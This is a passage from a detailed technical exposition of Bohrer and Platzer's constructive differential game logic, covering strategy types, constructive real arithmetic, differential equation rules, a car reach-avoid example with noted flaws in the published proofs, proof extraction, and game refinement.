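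In the earlier game (x := 0 ∩ x := 1)∗, Angel wants x = 0 and Demon keeps choosing 1. A program that always chooses another round has the right form at every step, so the greatest solution of the equation would include it. The least solution contains only strategies that eventually stop in every line of play, so it excludes this program. These strategies need not have an upper limit on the number of rounds. If Demon first picks a distance and Angel then covers at least one metre per round, her strategy always stops, but no fixed number of rounds is enough for all distances.

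When Demon controls the loop, Angel needs a proof that the goal holds now, in case he stops, and a strategy for another round, in case he continues. After that round she needs both again. The greatest solution is the right one because it includes programs that can keep playing rounds forever. As in CGL, a finite proof can describe such a program with an invariant.

Both solutions exist by the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which applies if the definition is monotone. Here, monotone means that a strategy for one goal can become a strategy for any weaker goal, which is the property behind CGL's monotonicity rule. Bohrer and Platzer prove this case by case in the extended version of their paper. For x := ∗, the active player keeps the same number and converts only the final proof. For a differential equation, she keeps the same duration and solution. The dual operator switches the players' roles, so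 Bohrer and Platzer have to prove the active and dormant cases together.

Their definition of the loop types uses arrows to list the ways to construct or use a strategy. The sum and product in the table correspond to the form that their procedure for playing the game uses for loops.

### Real numbers that a program can use

Bohrer and Platzer treat real numbers in the style of Errett Bishop, who developed a constructive version of analysis in the 1960s. Many familiar facts still hold in this version, including that the real numbers are uncountable. Bohrer and Platzer combine this approach with Type-2 computability, a standard for computing with infinite inputs. As in the zero game, a program reads approximations to its inputs and must be able to produce its output to any requested precision after reading only a finite amount of input.

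Only the functions have to be computable. A variable may hold a number whose digits no program could generate, as long as Angel's program can read approximations to it.

Every function that is computable in this sense is continuous. The program must produce an approximate output after reading only an approximate input, so inputs that are close enough must give nearly the same output. An exact test that returns 1 if x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise is discontinuous at zero, so no program can compute it. This is the obstacle in the zero game and in every exact comparison of real numbers. There is no constructive proof that, for all real numbers f and g, f < g, f = g or f > g.

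Strategies often need to compare numbers anyway. One workaround is to use min(f, g) and max(f, g), which are continuous. To find max(f, g) to within 0.001, a program approximates f and g to within 0.001 and returns the larger approximation. If f and g are equal, the program cannot confirm this from the approximations, but its result is still accurate to within 0.001.

Bohrer and Platzer explain the same idea with streams of binary digits. The program copies the digits that f and g share, then follows only one of the numbers from the first difference onward. Some numbers have two binary forms, such as 1.000… and 0.111…, but if f and g are two forms of the same number, either answer is correct. Ordinary binary digits are enough for min and max but not for addition. A program that adds 0.010101… and 0.101010… might never be able to determine whether its answer should begin with 0 or 1, so a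 full implementation needs a more flexible encoding.

These functions help when Angel chooses a number, but not always when she chooses a branch. Suppose Demon picks x and Angel wants y to be its absolute value. If she can set y to any real number, she can choose max(x, −x) and reach the goal exactly. If she can only choose between the branches y := x and y := −x, she has to know the sign of x, and no program can always choose correctly.

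The other way round the problem is comparison up to a tolerance. For any ε > 0, a program can establish that

f > g or f < g + ε.

The program decides from an estimate of f − g, as with the overlapping tests that made the zero game playable. In Bohrer and Platzer's slides, this rule replaces the law of excluded middle for comparisons. When f is slightly larger than g, both branches are correct, and the choice may depend on the approximations the program receives. Two runs with exactly the same numbers can therefore take different branches, so the strategy must be able to continue from either.

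Using a tolerance can weaken the goal. Angel may be able to prove only that a car stops between g − ε and g, rather than exactly at g. Bohrer and Platzer note that this is often enough to make a theorem provable, and that real agents only expect to reach their goals to finite precision.

Both methods assume that the program can obtain arbitrarily precise approximations, which a physical sensor cannot provide. If each input to max has an error of at most 1 cm, so does the result. But if the measured difference f − g can be wrong by up to 1 cm, the program can guarantee a correct comparison only when ε is more than 2 cm.

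### Letting the physics run

If Angel is active in the game x′ = f & ψ, her strategy contains five things:

1. a duration d ≥ 0;
2. a function sol that gives the value of x at each time from 0 to d;
3. a proof that sol solves the equation, meaning that sol(0) is the current value of x and the derivative of sol always equals f;
4. a proof that ψ holds at every time from 0 to d;
5. a proof that the goal holds at the end.

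If Demon is active, he provides the first four, and Angel's strategy must return the fifth for every duration and solution he could offer.

For example, suppose a car starts at x = 0 with speed v = 6 and brakes at a rate of 2, so x′ = v and v′ = −2, with the domain constraint v ≥ 0. After time r its speed is 6 − 2r and its position is 6r − r². If Angel controls the duration d and wants x ≥ 8, she can choose d = 2. The car is then at x = 8, and its speed has fallen from 6 to 2, so the constraint has held throughout.

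If Demon controls the duration, Angel can still guarantee 0 ≤ x ≤ 9. Demon can't choose more than 3 time units, because he has to prove that the speed stays at or above zero. One calculation covers the infinitely many durations d he may choose. The final position is d(6 − d), which is not negative, and this equals 9 − (3 − d)², which is at most 9.

The final state also records the rate of change, because proofs sometimes require it between moves. Each variable x is paired with a variable x′, which equals the value of f at the final position after the equation has run.

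If a differential equation had several solutions, the active player could choose which one to follow, although the game is meant to let that player choose only the duration. For x′ = 2√x starting at x = 0, x can stay at 0 forever, follow x = t², or stay at 0 for any length of time before rising. CdGL excludes such equations by requiring f to be effectively locally Lipschitz continuous wherever ψ holds.

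A function is Lipschitz continuous on a region if there is a number L such that the outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. "Locally" means that each state has a neighbourhood with such an L. "Effectively" means that a program can construct both the neighbourhood and L. For f = x², a program can take all points within distance 1 of x and set L = 2(|x| + 1). The function 2√x has no suitable L near zero because its graph becomes arbitrarily steep there.

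Under this condition, each starting state has at most one solution for any given duration, so Angel can answer every solution by answering every duration. A solution may exist only for a limited time. For example, if x′ = x² and x starts at 1, then x = 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1. Neither player can choose a duration of 1 or more, because no solution lasts that long.

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem says that a solution exists for at least a short time. Its constructive version also gives a procedure for calculating that solution. Evgeny Makarov and Bas Spitters had already formalized the procedure in Coq, and Bohrer and Platzer base their treatment of differential equations on this and related work. The procedure starts with a guess g for the solution and repeatedly replaces it with a new guess, whose value at time t is

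x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(r)) dr.

A solution is a function that this step leaves unchanged. On a short enough interval, the step brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor, so repeated steps converge to the solution.

For x′ = x with x(0) = 1, the first guess can be the constant 1. The next guesses are 1 + t and 1 + t + t²/2, and they approach the exponential function. At t = 0.5, the first four guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.625 and about 1.646, and the true value is about 1.649. Between t = 0 and t = 0.5, the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and each step at least halves the distance between successive guesses, so a program can calculate in advance that ten steps give an error below 0.001. The same method works for equations whose solutions have no formula, so a strategy can supply a solution as a program.

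Reasoning about rates also requires derivatives of terms, but some computable terms, such as max(x, −x) at x = 0, have none. Bohrer and Platzer write (f)′ for the rate at which f changes and define when a proof may conclude that (f)′ = g. The proof must supply the gradient of f, which lists the rate of change of f with respect to each variable, and show that g is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its variable's own rate of change. It must also show, for any requested accuracy, how close another state must be to the current one for the gradient to predict the change in f that accurately. For f = x², the gradient is 2x and (f)′ is 2x·x′. If f has no derivative, no equation (f)′ = g can be proved. While a differential equation is running, (f)′ equals the ordinary time derivative of f.

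### Reading answers from proofs

A proof of "there is an x with φ" is a dependent pair whose first component is the required number. This gives CdGL its Existential Property. If a program proves in state s that some x satisfies φ, we can obtain a real number f and a proof that φ holds in s when x is f. The slides by Bohrer and Platzer also give a version for all states at once, in which a single term supplies the number.

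Under the Disjunction Property, a program that proves "φ or ψ" in a particular state yields a proof of φ or a proof of ψ in that state. The type of "φ or ψ" is a sum, and the tag shows which side the program has proved. The program must have evidence for any assumptions it uses, because assuming "φ or ψ" is enough to prove "φ or ψ" without showing which side is true.

CGL also has both properties, but with real numbers, choosing a side of an "or" can require approximation. For the earlier example "x > 0 or x < 1", a program can compare up to a tolerance of 1.

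### Playing two strategies against each other

A strategy for one player is useful only if there is a way to run it. Bohrer and Platzer define a function called play that takes two strategies for the same game and runs them against each other. Suppose Angel is active with goal P, and Demon is dormant with goal Q. Demon normally needs no program, but here he has one. For every game α and starting state s, the type of play is

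⟨α⟩P(s) → [α]Q(s) → Σt. P(t) × Q(t).

The function `play` takes Angel's strategy and Demon's strategy and returns a final state t, with proofs that t meets both players' goals.

| Game | What play does |
| --- | --- |
| ?ψ | It gives Angel's proof of ψ to Demon's strategy and leaves the state unchanged. |
| x := f | It sets x to f. |
| x := ∗ | It sets x to the number in Angel's strategy and gives that number to Demon's strategy. |
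| α ∪ β | It reads Angel's tag, takes the matching half of Demon's pair, and plays that branch. |
| α; β | It plays α, which leaves a state and a strategy for each player in β, and then plays β. |
| αᵈ | It swaps the two strategies and plays α. |
| x′ = f & ψ | It moves x to the end of Angel's solution and gives her duration, solution and first two proofs to Demon's strategy. |
| α∗ | If Angel stops, it takes the proof of Q from Demon's strategy. If she goes on, it plays α and then returns to the loop. |

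Each entry matches a value from the active column of the earlier table with a function or pair from the dormant column. The procedure never has to handle a player who breaks the rules, because a winning strategy contains a proof for every test that its player must pass. It also never loops forever, because the least solution contains only strategies that stop.

The type of the function play also gives some assurance that it really plays the game. Because play must work for all goals P and Q, it can't inspect them to construct a suitable final state. It can get proofs of P and Q only from the two strategies, which provide them only after the game has ended. Type theorists call this kind of argument parametricity.

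For a small example, take one round of a tailgating game from Bohrer and Platzer's slides. Angel drives behind Demon at speed a, Demon drives at speed d, and dist is the distance between them:

a := ∗; ?(−3 ≤ a ≤ 3); {d := 1 ∪ d := −1}ᵈ; {t := 0; {t′ = 1, dist′ = d − a & t ≤ 2}; ?(t ≥ 1)}ᵈ

Angel picks her speed first. Demon then picks his speed and how long they drive, between 1 and 2 time units. Suppose dist starts at 10, Angel wants dist ≤ 8 at the end, and Demon wants dist ≥ 8.

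Angel's strategy is to drive at speed 3. The final distance is then 10 + (d − 3)t, which is at most 8 because d is at most 1 and t is at least 1. Demon's strategy is to drive at speed 1 for 1 time unit. The final distance is then 10 + (1 − a), which is at least 8 because a is at most 3. The function play runs these strategies as follows.

| Part of the game | What happens | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
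| a := ∗ | Angel's strategy supplies 3, and Demon's receives it. | a = 3, dist = 10 |
| ?(−3 ≤ a ≤ 3) | Angel's proof that 3 is in range goes to Demon's strategy. | unchanged |
| {d := 1 ∪ d := −1}ᵈ | The strategies swap roles. Demon's has the left tag, so play takes the left half of Angel's pair. | d = 1 |
| t := 0 | The clock restarts. | t = 0 |
| the differential equation | Demon's strategy supplies the duration 1, the solution dist(r) = 10 − 2r with t(r) = r, and a proof that t stays at or below 2. | t = 1, dist = 8 |
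| ?(t ≥ 1) | Demon's proof that 1 ≥ 1 goes to Angel's strategy, which uses it to prove dist ≤ 8. | unchanged |

The game ends with dist = 8 and a proof of each goal. Neither player could have guaranteed more. For example, Demon has no strategy that guarantees dist > 8, because playing it against Angel's strategy would produce a distance both at most 8 and greater than 8.

The same reasoning proves that CdGL is consistent. Suppose some state had programs of both types ⟨α⟩φ and [α]¬φ. Running them against each other with play would produce a final state with proofs of both φ and ¬φ, which together would prove a falsehood in the underlying type theory. If that theory is consistent, the two programs cannot both exist. This is the earlier argument that at most one player wins, carried out in type theory.

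An interpreter only needs to run two programs against each other, but a real controller faces an environment that provides no strategy or proofs. Bohrer and Platzer therefore propose that a synthesis tool fix Angel's strategy and treat Demon as a black box, checking only that his observable behaviour follows the rules.

### Proofs on paper

Bohrer and Platzer proved their results about CdGL by hand, not in a proof assistant, although some of the analysis results they rely on have been proved in Coq. The obstacle is the definition of loops. The type for ⟨α∗⟩P refers to itself inside ⟨α⟩W, and the meaning of ⟨α⟩W depends on the game α. Showing that this definition is monotone, and therefore has a least solution, requires induction over all games. Coq accepts a self-referential type only if its own simple checks can show that the definition is safe, so it rejects this one.

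The translation also computes types by recursion on games, which can make some type theories inconsistent. Bohrer and Platzer avoid the known danger by assuming a predicative theory, in which a definition cannot quantify over a collection that includes the thing being defined. In *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020), they again left their proofs unmechanized because of the loop types. They added that they used universe polymorphism heavily, which lets a definition work at several levels of types.

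## Proof rules, and a car that must stop at its goal

Building a CdGL strategy directly in type theory would require writing out every solution and every piece of evidence. The CdGL proof calculus breaks this work into small steps. Each rule reduces a game to simpler games and adds a piece to the program that plays it. Most of the rules for discrete moves come from CGL, and the rules for differential equations are constructive versions of those for dGL.

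### What each rule adds to the program

The tailgating game from the previous section illustrates the rules. Angel picks her speed a, then Demon picks his speed d and the driving time. Angel wants the distance, dist, to fall from 10 to 8 or less. Her proof handles the moves in the order they are played.

| Move | What the proof needs | What this adds to Angel's program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a := ∗ | A witness, here 3. The rest of the proof may assume a = 3. | The assignment a := 3 |
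| ?(−3 ≤ a ≤ 3) | A proof that 3 is in the permitted range | Evidence for the test |
| {d := 1 ∪ d := −1}ᵈ | Two proofs that she can win the rest, one for d = 1 and one for d = −1 | A branch for each of Demon's choices |
| The drive, for a time t that Demon picks | A proof that 10 + (d − 3)t ≤ 8 whenever 1 ≤ t ≤ 2 | Evidence for the goal, but no move |

If Angel chose d herself, one of the two proofs in the third row would be enough, and her program would contain a tag naming that branch.

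The rules in the table build proofs, and the calculus also has elimination rules for using existing proofs. A proof of [α ∪ β]φ contains a strategy for each branch, so a later step can use either one. In a proof of ⟨α ∪ β⟩φ, Angel's choice may depend on the state, so a later step has to handle both branches.

Bohrer and Platzer also let the tailgating game repeat. If Demon decides when to stop, Angel's proof needs an invariant, as in CGL. To keep the distance from ever dropping below 10, she can use the invariant dist ≥ 10. Driving at −1 preserves it in every round, because the distance then changes at rate d + 1, which is never negative. Her program repeats a := −1 until Demon stops the game.

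Now suppose that Angel decides when to stop and wants to close the gap completely, so that dist ≤ 0. The convergence rule works like CGL's rule for terminating loops. It needs an invariant J and a metric M, which measures how far she still has to go, and she stops once M ≤ 0. The premise for a single round is

J, M > 0, M₀ = M ⊢ ⟨α⟩(J ∧ M ≺ M₀),

where M₀ stores the value of M from before the round.

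The order ≺ must be well-founded, meaning no sequence of values can descend forever. The ordinary order on positive real numbers is not well-founded, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … descends forever. Bohrer and Platzer therefore require a minimum drop. In the tailgating game, M is the distance, and p ≺ q means p + 2 ≤ q. When Angel drives at 3, the distance falls by at least 2 every round, so five rounds are enough.

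Her program cannot test exactly whether M ≤ 0. When it is unsure, it can play on, which costs one unnecessary round.

The metric in the CdGL rule can be a single number or a pair. Platzer's *Game Proofs & Separations* gives a convergence rule for dGL with a real-valued counter that falls by 1 in each round, and uses it to prove that repeatedly subtracting 1 brings any x ≥ 0 below 1. The counter's starting value limits the number of rounds, but some games have no limit that is fixed at the start. One is the earlier game in which Angel covers a distance that Demon picks, if he picks it during the first round. For this game, the CdGL rule can use a pair whose first entry records whether Demon has still to pick and whose second entry is the remaining distance. The order compares the first entries, and then the second entries if the first are equal, so the pair decreases even if Demon picks an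 enormous distance.

### Why two winning strategies may not combine

The monotonicity rule, which replaces the goal φ of a game α with a weaker goal ψ, carries over from CGL. The extracted program plays the strategy for φ, then converts the evidence for φ into evidence for ψ. Existing assumptions refer to the old values of any variables that α may change, so the rule renames those variables in the assumptions before using them to prove ψ from φ.

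Logicians call the stronger principle that fails for games axiom K:

[α](φ → ψ) → ([α]φ → [α]ψ)

It holds for hybrid systems, where [α]φ means that φ holds after every run. In a game, a player may use different strategies to satisfy the two assumptions, as in the earlier example with x := 0 ∩ x := 1. Platzer illustrates this with robot football. A team can ensure that it scores every time it passes the ball simply by never passing. It can also ensure that it always passes. But neither strategy ensures that it always scores. Monotonicity avoids the problem because it requires φ → ψ to hold regardless of how anyone plays.

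For a similar reason, the invariant rule requires Angel to restore J assuming only J. Platzer describes a team that can power down its robots so that, after any number of rounds, the batteries would last one more round of play. Powering down does not give the team a way to play every round without emptying the batteries.

Games even lack the principle that a fact stays true if its variables don't change. Suppose x = 0 and Angel is the dormant player in y := 0; {?(y = 1)}ᵈ. The game never changes x, but Angel cannot guarantee x = 0 at the end, because she fails the test and loses. Bohrer and Platzer therefore use a weaker rule, which preserves such a fact if Angel has a strategy for finishing the game. They need this rule even to carry facts such as B > 0 from one round of the driving game to the next.

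### Rules for continuous motion

When a differential equation has a known solution, a proof can use the solution's formula to show that the goal holds for the duration Angel picks, or for every duration Demon can pick. For example, a car that starts at position x with speed v and has constant acceleration a will, after time r, have speed v + ar and position x + vr + ar²/2.

Many equations have no solution formula, and the other rules reason about rates of change instead.

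- **Differential invariants** show that a comparison stays true. If f ≥ g at the start and f′ ≥ g′ throughout, then f ≥ g throughout. Suppose a car brakes at rate B, so x′ = v and v′ = −B. The quantity x + v²/(2B) is the point where the car will stop. Its rate of change is v + v(−B)/B = 0, so it stays at or below any limit that it met at the start.
- **Differential cuts** prove a useful fact first and add it to the domain constraint. If x′ = v and v′ = 1, with x and v both nonnegative at the start, then x ≥ 0 stays true, but the proof has to know the sign of v. A cut establishes v ≥ 0, and x ≥ 0 follows.
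- **Differential weakening** ignores the equation and uses only the domain constraint. After a drive with the constraint t ≤ T, the clock reads at most T.
- **Differential ghosts** add a variable that exists only in the proof. If x′ = −x and x starts positive, x shrinks but never reaches zero. Add y with y′ = y/2, starting at 1/√x. The rate of change of xy² is −xy² + xy² = 0, so xy² is always 1 and x stays positive. The equation for y must be linear in y, so that the solution for y lasts as long as the one for x.
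- **Differential variants** show that Angel can reach a goal by letting the equation run. To make h ≥ g true, she picks a duration d and a rate ε such that h − g starts at −dε or more and rises at rate ε or faster. If x′ = 1 + x² and x starts at 0, then x rises at rate 1 or faster, so d = 1 is enough to reach x ≥ 1. She must also prove that the solution lasts that long. This one grows without bound after about 1.57 time units, so the same estimate with d = 2 would not prove that x reaches 2.

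Only the differential variant rule, and the solution rule when Angel is active, add a move to Angel's program, which is her choice of how long the differential equation runs. The other rules contribute evidence. Differential invariants need differentiable terms, so they cannot directly handle min and max where the two inputs cross.

### Driving to a goal

In the driving game from *Constructive Hybrid Games*, the car starts at rest at x = 0 and has a goal at x = g. Write Round for one round of play, in which Angel picks the acceleration and Demon the driving time:

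Round = a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A); t := 0; {t′ = 1, x′ = v, v′ = a & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}ᵈ

Bohrer and Platzer state three theorems about the car. Each assumes x = v = 0 and positive A, B and T. The safety and reach-avoid theorems also need g ≥ 0, which the printed assumptions omit.

| Theorem | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | ⟨{Round}×⟩ x ≤ g | However long Demon plays, the car does not pass the goal. |
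| Liveness | ⟨{Round; {?(t ≥ T/2)}ᵈ}∗⟩ x ≥ g | Angel can get the car at least as far as the goal. |
| Reach-avoid | ⟨{Round; ?(x ≤ g); {?(t ≥ T/2)}ᵈ}∗⟩ (x = g ∧ v = 0) | Angel can stop the car at the goal without ever passing it. |

With A = 2, B = 4, T = 0.5 and g = 100, in metres and seconds, Angel can satisfy the safety theorem by never moving and the liveness theorem by holding full throttle and passing the goal at 20 metres per second. Proving both theorems would not show whether one strategy can satisfy both, for the same reason that axiom K fails. The reach-avoid theorem requires a single strategy that satisfies both.

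The test t ≥ T/2 prevents Demon from winning by making the rounds ever shorter. Without it, he could let the first round last 0.25 seconds and each later round half as long as the one before. However many rounds they played, less than half a second would pass, and even at full throttle the car would cover less than 25 centimetres. Bohrer and Platzer call this Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many shrinking parts. The safety theorem does not need the test, because a car that hardly moves is still safe.

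The order of the tests in the reach-avoid game also matters. Angel's test x ≤ g comes before Demon's test of the clock, so she loses if the car has passed the goal, even if Demon ended the round too early. Because Demon could end the round at any moment, her strategy has to keep the car at or before the goal throughout, although the test occurs only between rounds.

The printed reach-avoid formula has a trivial solution, although Bohrer and Platzer describe the specification as immune to them. Angel can brake while the car is standing still. The speed would immediately become negative, so Demon can run the equation only for zero time. He then fails the test t ≥ T/2, and Angel wins without the car ever moving. The printed liveness formula allows the same trivial solution.

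One repair is to let Demon end a round early once braking has stopped the car, by changing his test to t ≥ T/2 ∨ (a < 0 ∧ v = 0). He then always has a legal move, so Angel has to drive to the goal to win. She can do this by accelerating at 2 for one round, computing the constant braking rate v²/(2(g − x)) that would stop the car at g, and braking at that rate from then on. The trip takes between about 200 and 400 seconds, depending on how long Demon lets the first round last. Every later round lasts at least a quarter of a second unless the car has stopped, so 1,600 braking rounds are always enough. Extra rounds leave a stopped car where it is, so Angel does not need to detect exactly when v = 0.

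### How much acceleration is safe

A useful controller should go faster than that. To prove safety, Angel can use the invariant that the car is still able to stop in time:

v ≥ 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ g

The fraction is the distance that the car needs to stop from speed v with full brakes. Suppose Angel picks a and Demon returns control after time t. The car is then at x + vt + at²/2 with speed v + at, so the nearest point where it can stop is

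S(t) = x + vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2B).

The rate at which S(t) changes with t is (v + at)(1 + a/B). Neither factor is negative, because the car does not roll backwards and a is at least −B. The stopping point therefore moves forward or stays put as Demon waits, and the worst case is the longest round, t = T. If v + aT ≥ 0, the acceleration a is safe when

x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) ≤ g.

If v + aT < 0, the car stops before the round can reach time T. Its stopping point is x − v²/(2a), which must be at most g. The first formula would be dangerous here because it would use a negative speed at time T and can put the stopping point too early.

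Suppose the car is at x = 80 with v = 10.

| Acceleration | Position after 0.5 s | Speed after 0.5 s | Braking distance | Stopping point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 85.25 | 11 | 15.125 | 100.375 |
| 1 | 85.125 | 10.5 | about 13.78 | about 98.9 |
| −4 | 84.5 | 8 | 8 | 92.5 |

Full throttle fails by 37.5 centimetres, but a = 1 passes, and the limit on a is just under 1.75. Full braking is always safe because it leaves the stopping point where it was at the start of the round, here 92.5. Angel can therefore restore the invariant in every round, and the invariant rule then proves the safety theorem.

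A program cannot compare S(T) with 100 exactly, but it can compare them up to a tolerance and brake when the result is uncertain. The condition can also serve as a runtime check on accelerations from another controller.

### A speed that is neither too high nor too low

The safety invariant allows the car to stand still, so it is not enough to prove that the car arrives. In the appendix to their preprint, Bohrer and Platzer prove the reach-avoid theorem with a velocity envelope, which gives both a maximum and a minimum speed at each position. To simplify the algebra, they limit both acceleration and braking to C = min(A, B). In the running example C is 2, so their car uses only half its braking power.

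The maximum speed at position x is

min(√(2Cx), √(2C(g − x))).

The first square root is the car's speed at x if it accelerates at C from the start. The second is the highest speed from which it can stop by g when braking at C. The curves meet at the midpoint, where the limit is about 14.1 metres per second. At x = 80 the limit is about 8.94, so the state in the table above, with v = 10, is outside this envelope, even though brakes with B = 4 could still stop the car in time.

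The minimum speed has the same form as the maximum, with a lower rate in place of C. To get this rate, Bohrer and Platzer find the last position from which a full round at acceleration C takes the car no further than the midpoint. In the example this is x ≈ 43.2, where the maximum speed is about 13.1. A car at that position and speed could stop exactly at the goal by braking at a constant rate of about 1.52. With this rate, the minimum speed at x = 80 is about 7.8. The construction needs g > CT², which is half a metre here, because otherwise no position before the midpoint is suitable. The theorem does not state this condition.

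In each round, Angel's strategy predicts the car's state at time T and solves for the acceleration that would put its stopping point exactly at g:

a = (√(C(CT² + 8(g − x) − 4Tv)) − CT − 2v) / (2T)

If this is more than C, she uses C instead. To choose, she only has to compute a minimum, which a program can do to any precision, so she never has to decide exactly whether the car has reached the point where it should ease off.

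The convergence rule then needs a metric, and Bohrer and Platzer use the remaining distance g − x. They argue that the envelope makes the car either reach the goal or cover a minimum distance in every round. The minimum is the lower braking rate times T²/8, or about 4.7 centimetres, which guarantees arrival within roughly 2,100 rounds. A typical trip takes only a few dozen rounds, because a car that speeds up and slows down at rate 2 covers 100 metres in about 14 seconds.

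Near the goal, the printed strategy makes the mistake described above for v + aT < 0. For example, the state x = 99.99, v = 0.18 lies inside the envelope. There the formula gives an acceleration of about −0.70 and predicts a negative speed at time T. The real car would stop after about 2.3 centimetres, 1.3 centimetres past the goal. If Demon lets the round last a quarter of a second, Angel fails the test x ≤ g and loses.

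Angel can repair the strategy by braking at v²/(2(g − x)) whenever g − x is less than vT/2. This rate stops the car exactly at the goal. In the example it is 1.62, within the limit of 2. The two formulas agree when g − x = vT/2, so the braking rate does not jump at the switch, and a program does not have to detect that point exactly.

### Soundness as extraction

Bohrer and Platzer prove that the calculus is sound, meaning that if Γ ⊢ φ has a proof, then a single program turns evidence for Γ into evidence for φ in every state. They build this program rule by rule, as they did for CGL. The soundness proof is constructive, so it is also an algorithm that translates any CdGL proof into a program in type theory. When the theorem has the form ⟨α⟩φ or [α]φ, that program is Angel's winning strategy, and the play function of the previous section can run it.

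For discrete moves, the translation is close to the one for CGL. In their paper on discrete games, Bohrer and Platzer give a small example of a loop in which Angel repeats x := x + 1 until x > y. Her program stops if x > y, and otherwise plays a round and calls itself.

The translation also has to keep evidence correct when the state changes. Four lemmas handle this:

- Renaming a variable throughout a formula and its proof leaves the proof correct.
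- Substituting a term for a variable is safe as long as no move in the formula changes the variable or anything that the term depends on.
- Only the variables that a formula mentions affect whether it has a proof.
- Playing a game changes only the variables that the game can assign.

The rules for differential equations rely on constructive analysis. Differential invariants and variants use a constructive version of the mean value theorem, which links how much a quantity changes to its rate of change. A differential cut works because the beginning of a solution is itself a solution. The constructive Picard–Lindelöf theorem supplies an algorithm that computes, to any precision, the new variable a ghost introduces.

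Extraction starts from a finished proof, and once the game rules have removed all the moves from a CdGL proof, facts about real numbers remain to be proved, such as the inequality for the car's stopping point. In classical logic, an algorithm that Alfred Tarski published in 1951 can decide any such statement that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers. Its answers do not carry over directly to constructive logic, because classical arithmetic accepts the statement behind the zero game, "x = 0 or x ≠ 0" for every real number x, and constructive arithmetic does not. It is an open problem whether constructive real arithmetic has its own decision procedure, so people prove these facts by hand in the underlying type theory.

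Not all of this arithmetic affects what the program does. Angel supplies her acceleration as a witness earlier in the proof, and a plain inequality about it adds no further choice. The car example's progress proof does include an "or", because it has to distinguish the last round from earlier ones. Bohrer and Platzer make this distinction by comparing the remaining distance with a threshold, up to a tolerance.

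An inequality must be true even if it adds no choice to the program, or the program loses. The car overshoots near the goal because one of these hand-proved facts is not always true. The appendix argues that if the state at time T is safe, every earlier state in the round is safe too, but this fails when the car would stop before T. A complete formal proof would have exposed the gap, but the appendix gives only informal arguments for its arithmetic, and at first no software could check a CdGL proof. Bohrer and Platzer note in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* that before their language Kaisar, people could write such proofs only by hand in the low-level calculus.

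## Refinement between games, and turning a won game into a hybrid system

A CdGL proof contains a program in type theory, but existing tools that generate code from proved models work on hybrid systems. VeriPhy, for example, compiles a proved system into a monitored controller. To make such tools usable for games, Bohrer and Platzer show in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* how to turn a game and a proof that Angel wins it into a hybrid system that fixes Angel's strategy and leaves Demon's choices open. They call this construction reification. The idea was folklore, and earlier work contained examples, but they knew of no previous general algorithm or correctness theorem.

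A correctness theorem has to relate the finished system to the original game for every goal, including goals nobody considered when writing the proof. Refinement is a relation between games that does this.

### Comparing two games

A game α refines a game β if a program can convert every winning strategy for α, whatever the goal, into a winning strategy for β with the same goal. There are two versions, which differ in Angel's role:

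- Demonic refinement, α ≤[] β, converts her strategies as the dormant player. For every goal P, it turns a proof of [α]P into a proof of [β]P.
- Angelic refinement, α ≤⟨⟩ β, does the same for her strategies as the active player, from ⟨α⟩P to ⟨β⟩P.

The dual operator translates between angelic and demonic refinement, because α ≤⟨⟩ β holds exactly when αᵈ ≤[] βᵈ does. Bohrer and Platzer state their rules for the demonic version, since only Demon's choices remain after reification. In the rest of this section, "refines" and ≤ mean demonic refinement. Angel starts as the dormant player, so her moves are the ones under a dual.

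For example, x := ∗ refines x := 5, because if Angel can win whatever number Demon picks for x, she can also win when x is 5. The game on the left of the refinement symbol is always at least as hard for Angel as the game on the right.

A refinement is a formula, so it can be true in some states and false in others. In *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, Prebet and Platzer (2024) compare the program that does nothing with x := 1. The two are interchangeable if x is already 1, and otherwise neither refines the other. Refinements can also appear inside larger formulas. For instance, [γ](α ≤ β) means that Angel can play γ so that α refines β afterwards.

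If a refinement covered all goals, including those that contain refinements, its definition could become circular in a way that CdGL's predicative type theory forbids. Bohrer and Platzer therefore give every formula a rank, the lowest level of types at which it has a meaning. A refinement marked i covers only goals of rank i or lower and has rank i + 1, so it never covers itself. Ranks matter only when a proof uses a refinement to move a goal from one game to another, and software can infer them.

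### Rules for discrete moves

Most of the rules for single moves follow directly from the definition.

| Refinement | Condition | How Angel's strategy carries over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {x := f}ᵈ ≤ {x := ∗}ᵈ | none | Where she may pick any number, she picks f. |
| αᵈ ≤ {α ∪ β}ᵈ | none | Where she may pick either branch, she picks α. |
| {?φ}ᵈ ≤ {?ψ}ᵈ | φ → ψ | She converts her evidence for φ into evidence for ψ. |
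| x := ∗ ≤ x := f | none | She has a reply to every number, including f. |
| α ∪ β ≤ α | none | She has a reply to both branches, including α. |
| ?φ ≤ ?ψ | ψ → φ | Demon now proves ψ, and she converts his evidence into the evidence for φ that her strategy expects. |

Angel can commit to a branch or a number in advance, and any strategy that wins under this commitment also wins the original game.

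Sequences are harder. Ideally, we could show that α₁; β₁ refines α₂; β₂ by comparing the first parts and then the second parts. Often β₁ refines β₂ only because of what happened in α₁, so the natural condition for the second comparison is [α₁](β₁ ≤ β₂), but this is too weak if α₁ is a game.

For a counterexample, let α₁ and α₂ both be x := 0 ∩ x := 1, where Angel picks the number. Let β₁ be her test {?(x = 1)}ᵈ, and let β₂ be the impossible test {?ff}ᵈ. When x = 0, β₁ refines β₂ because Angel has no winning strategy for β₁ to convert into one for β₂. She can pick 0, so the condition holds. But she can pass the test in α₁; β₁ by picking 1, while nobody can pass the one in α₂; β₂. She cannot make the refinement true and win the game with the same choice. Axiom K fails for games for the same reason.

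CdGL therefore has two sequencing rules. Both require α₁ to refine α₂.

- The rule ;S requires α₁ to be a hybrid system. Angel then has no choices in α₁, so β₁ only has to refine β₂ in the states that α₁ can reach.
- The rule ;G lets α₁ be any game, but β₁ must refine β₂ in every state.

Reification needs ;S, because later steps of a strategy usually depend on facts that earlier steps established. Comparing two arbitrary games needs ;G.

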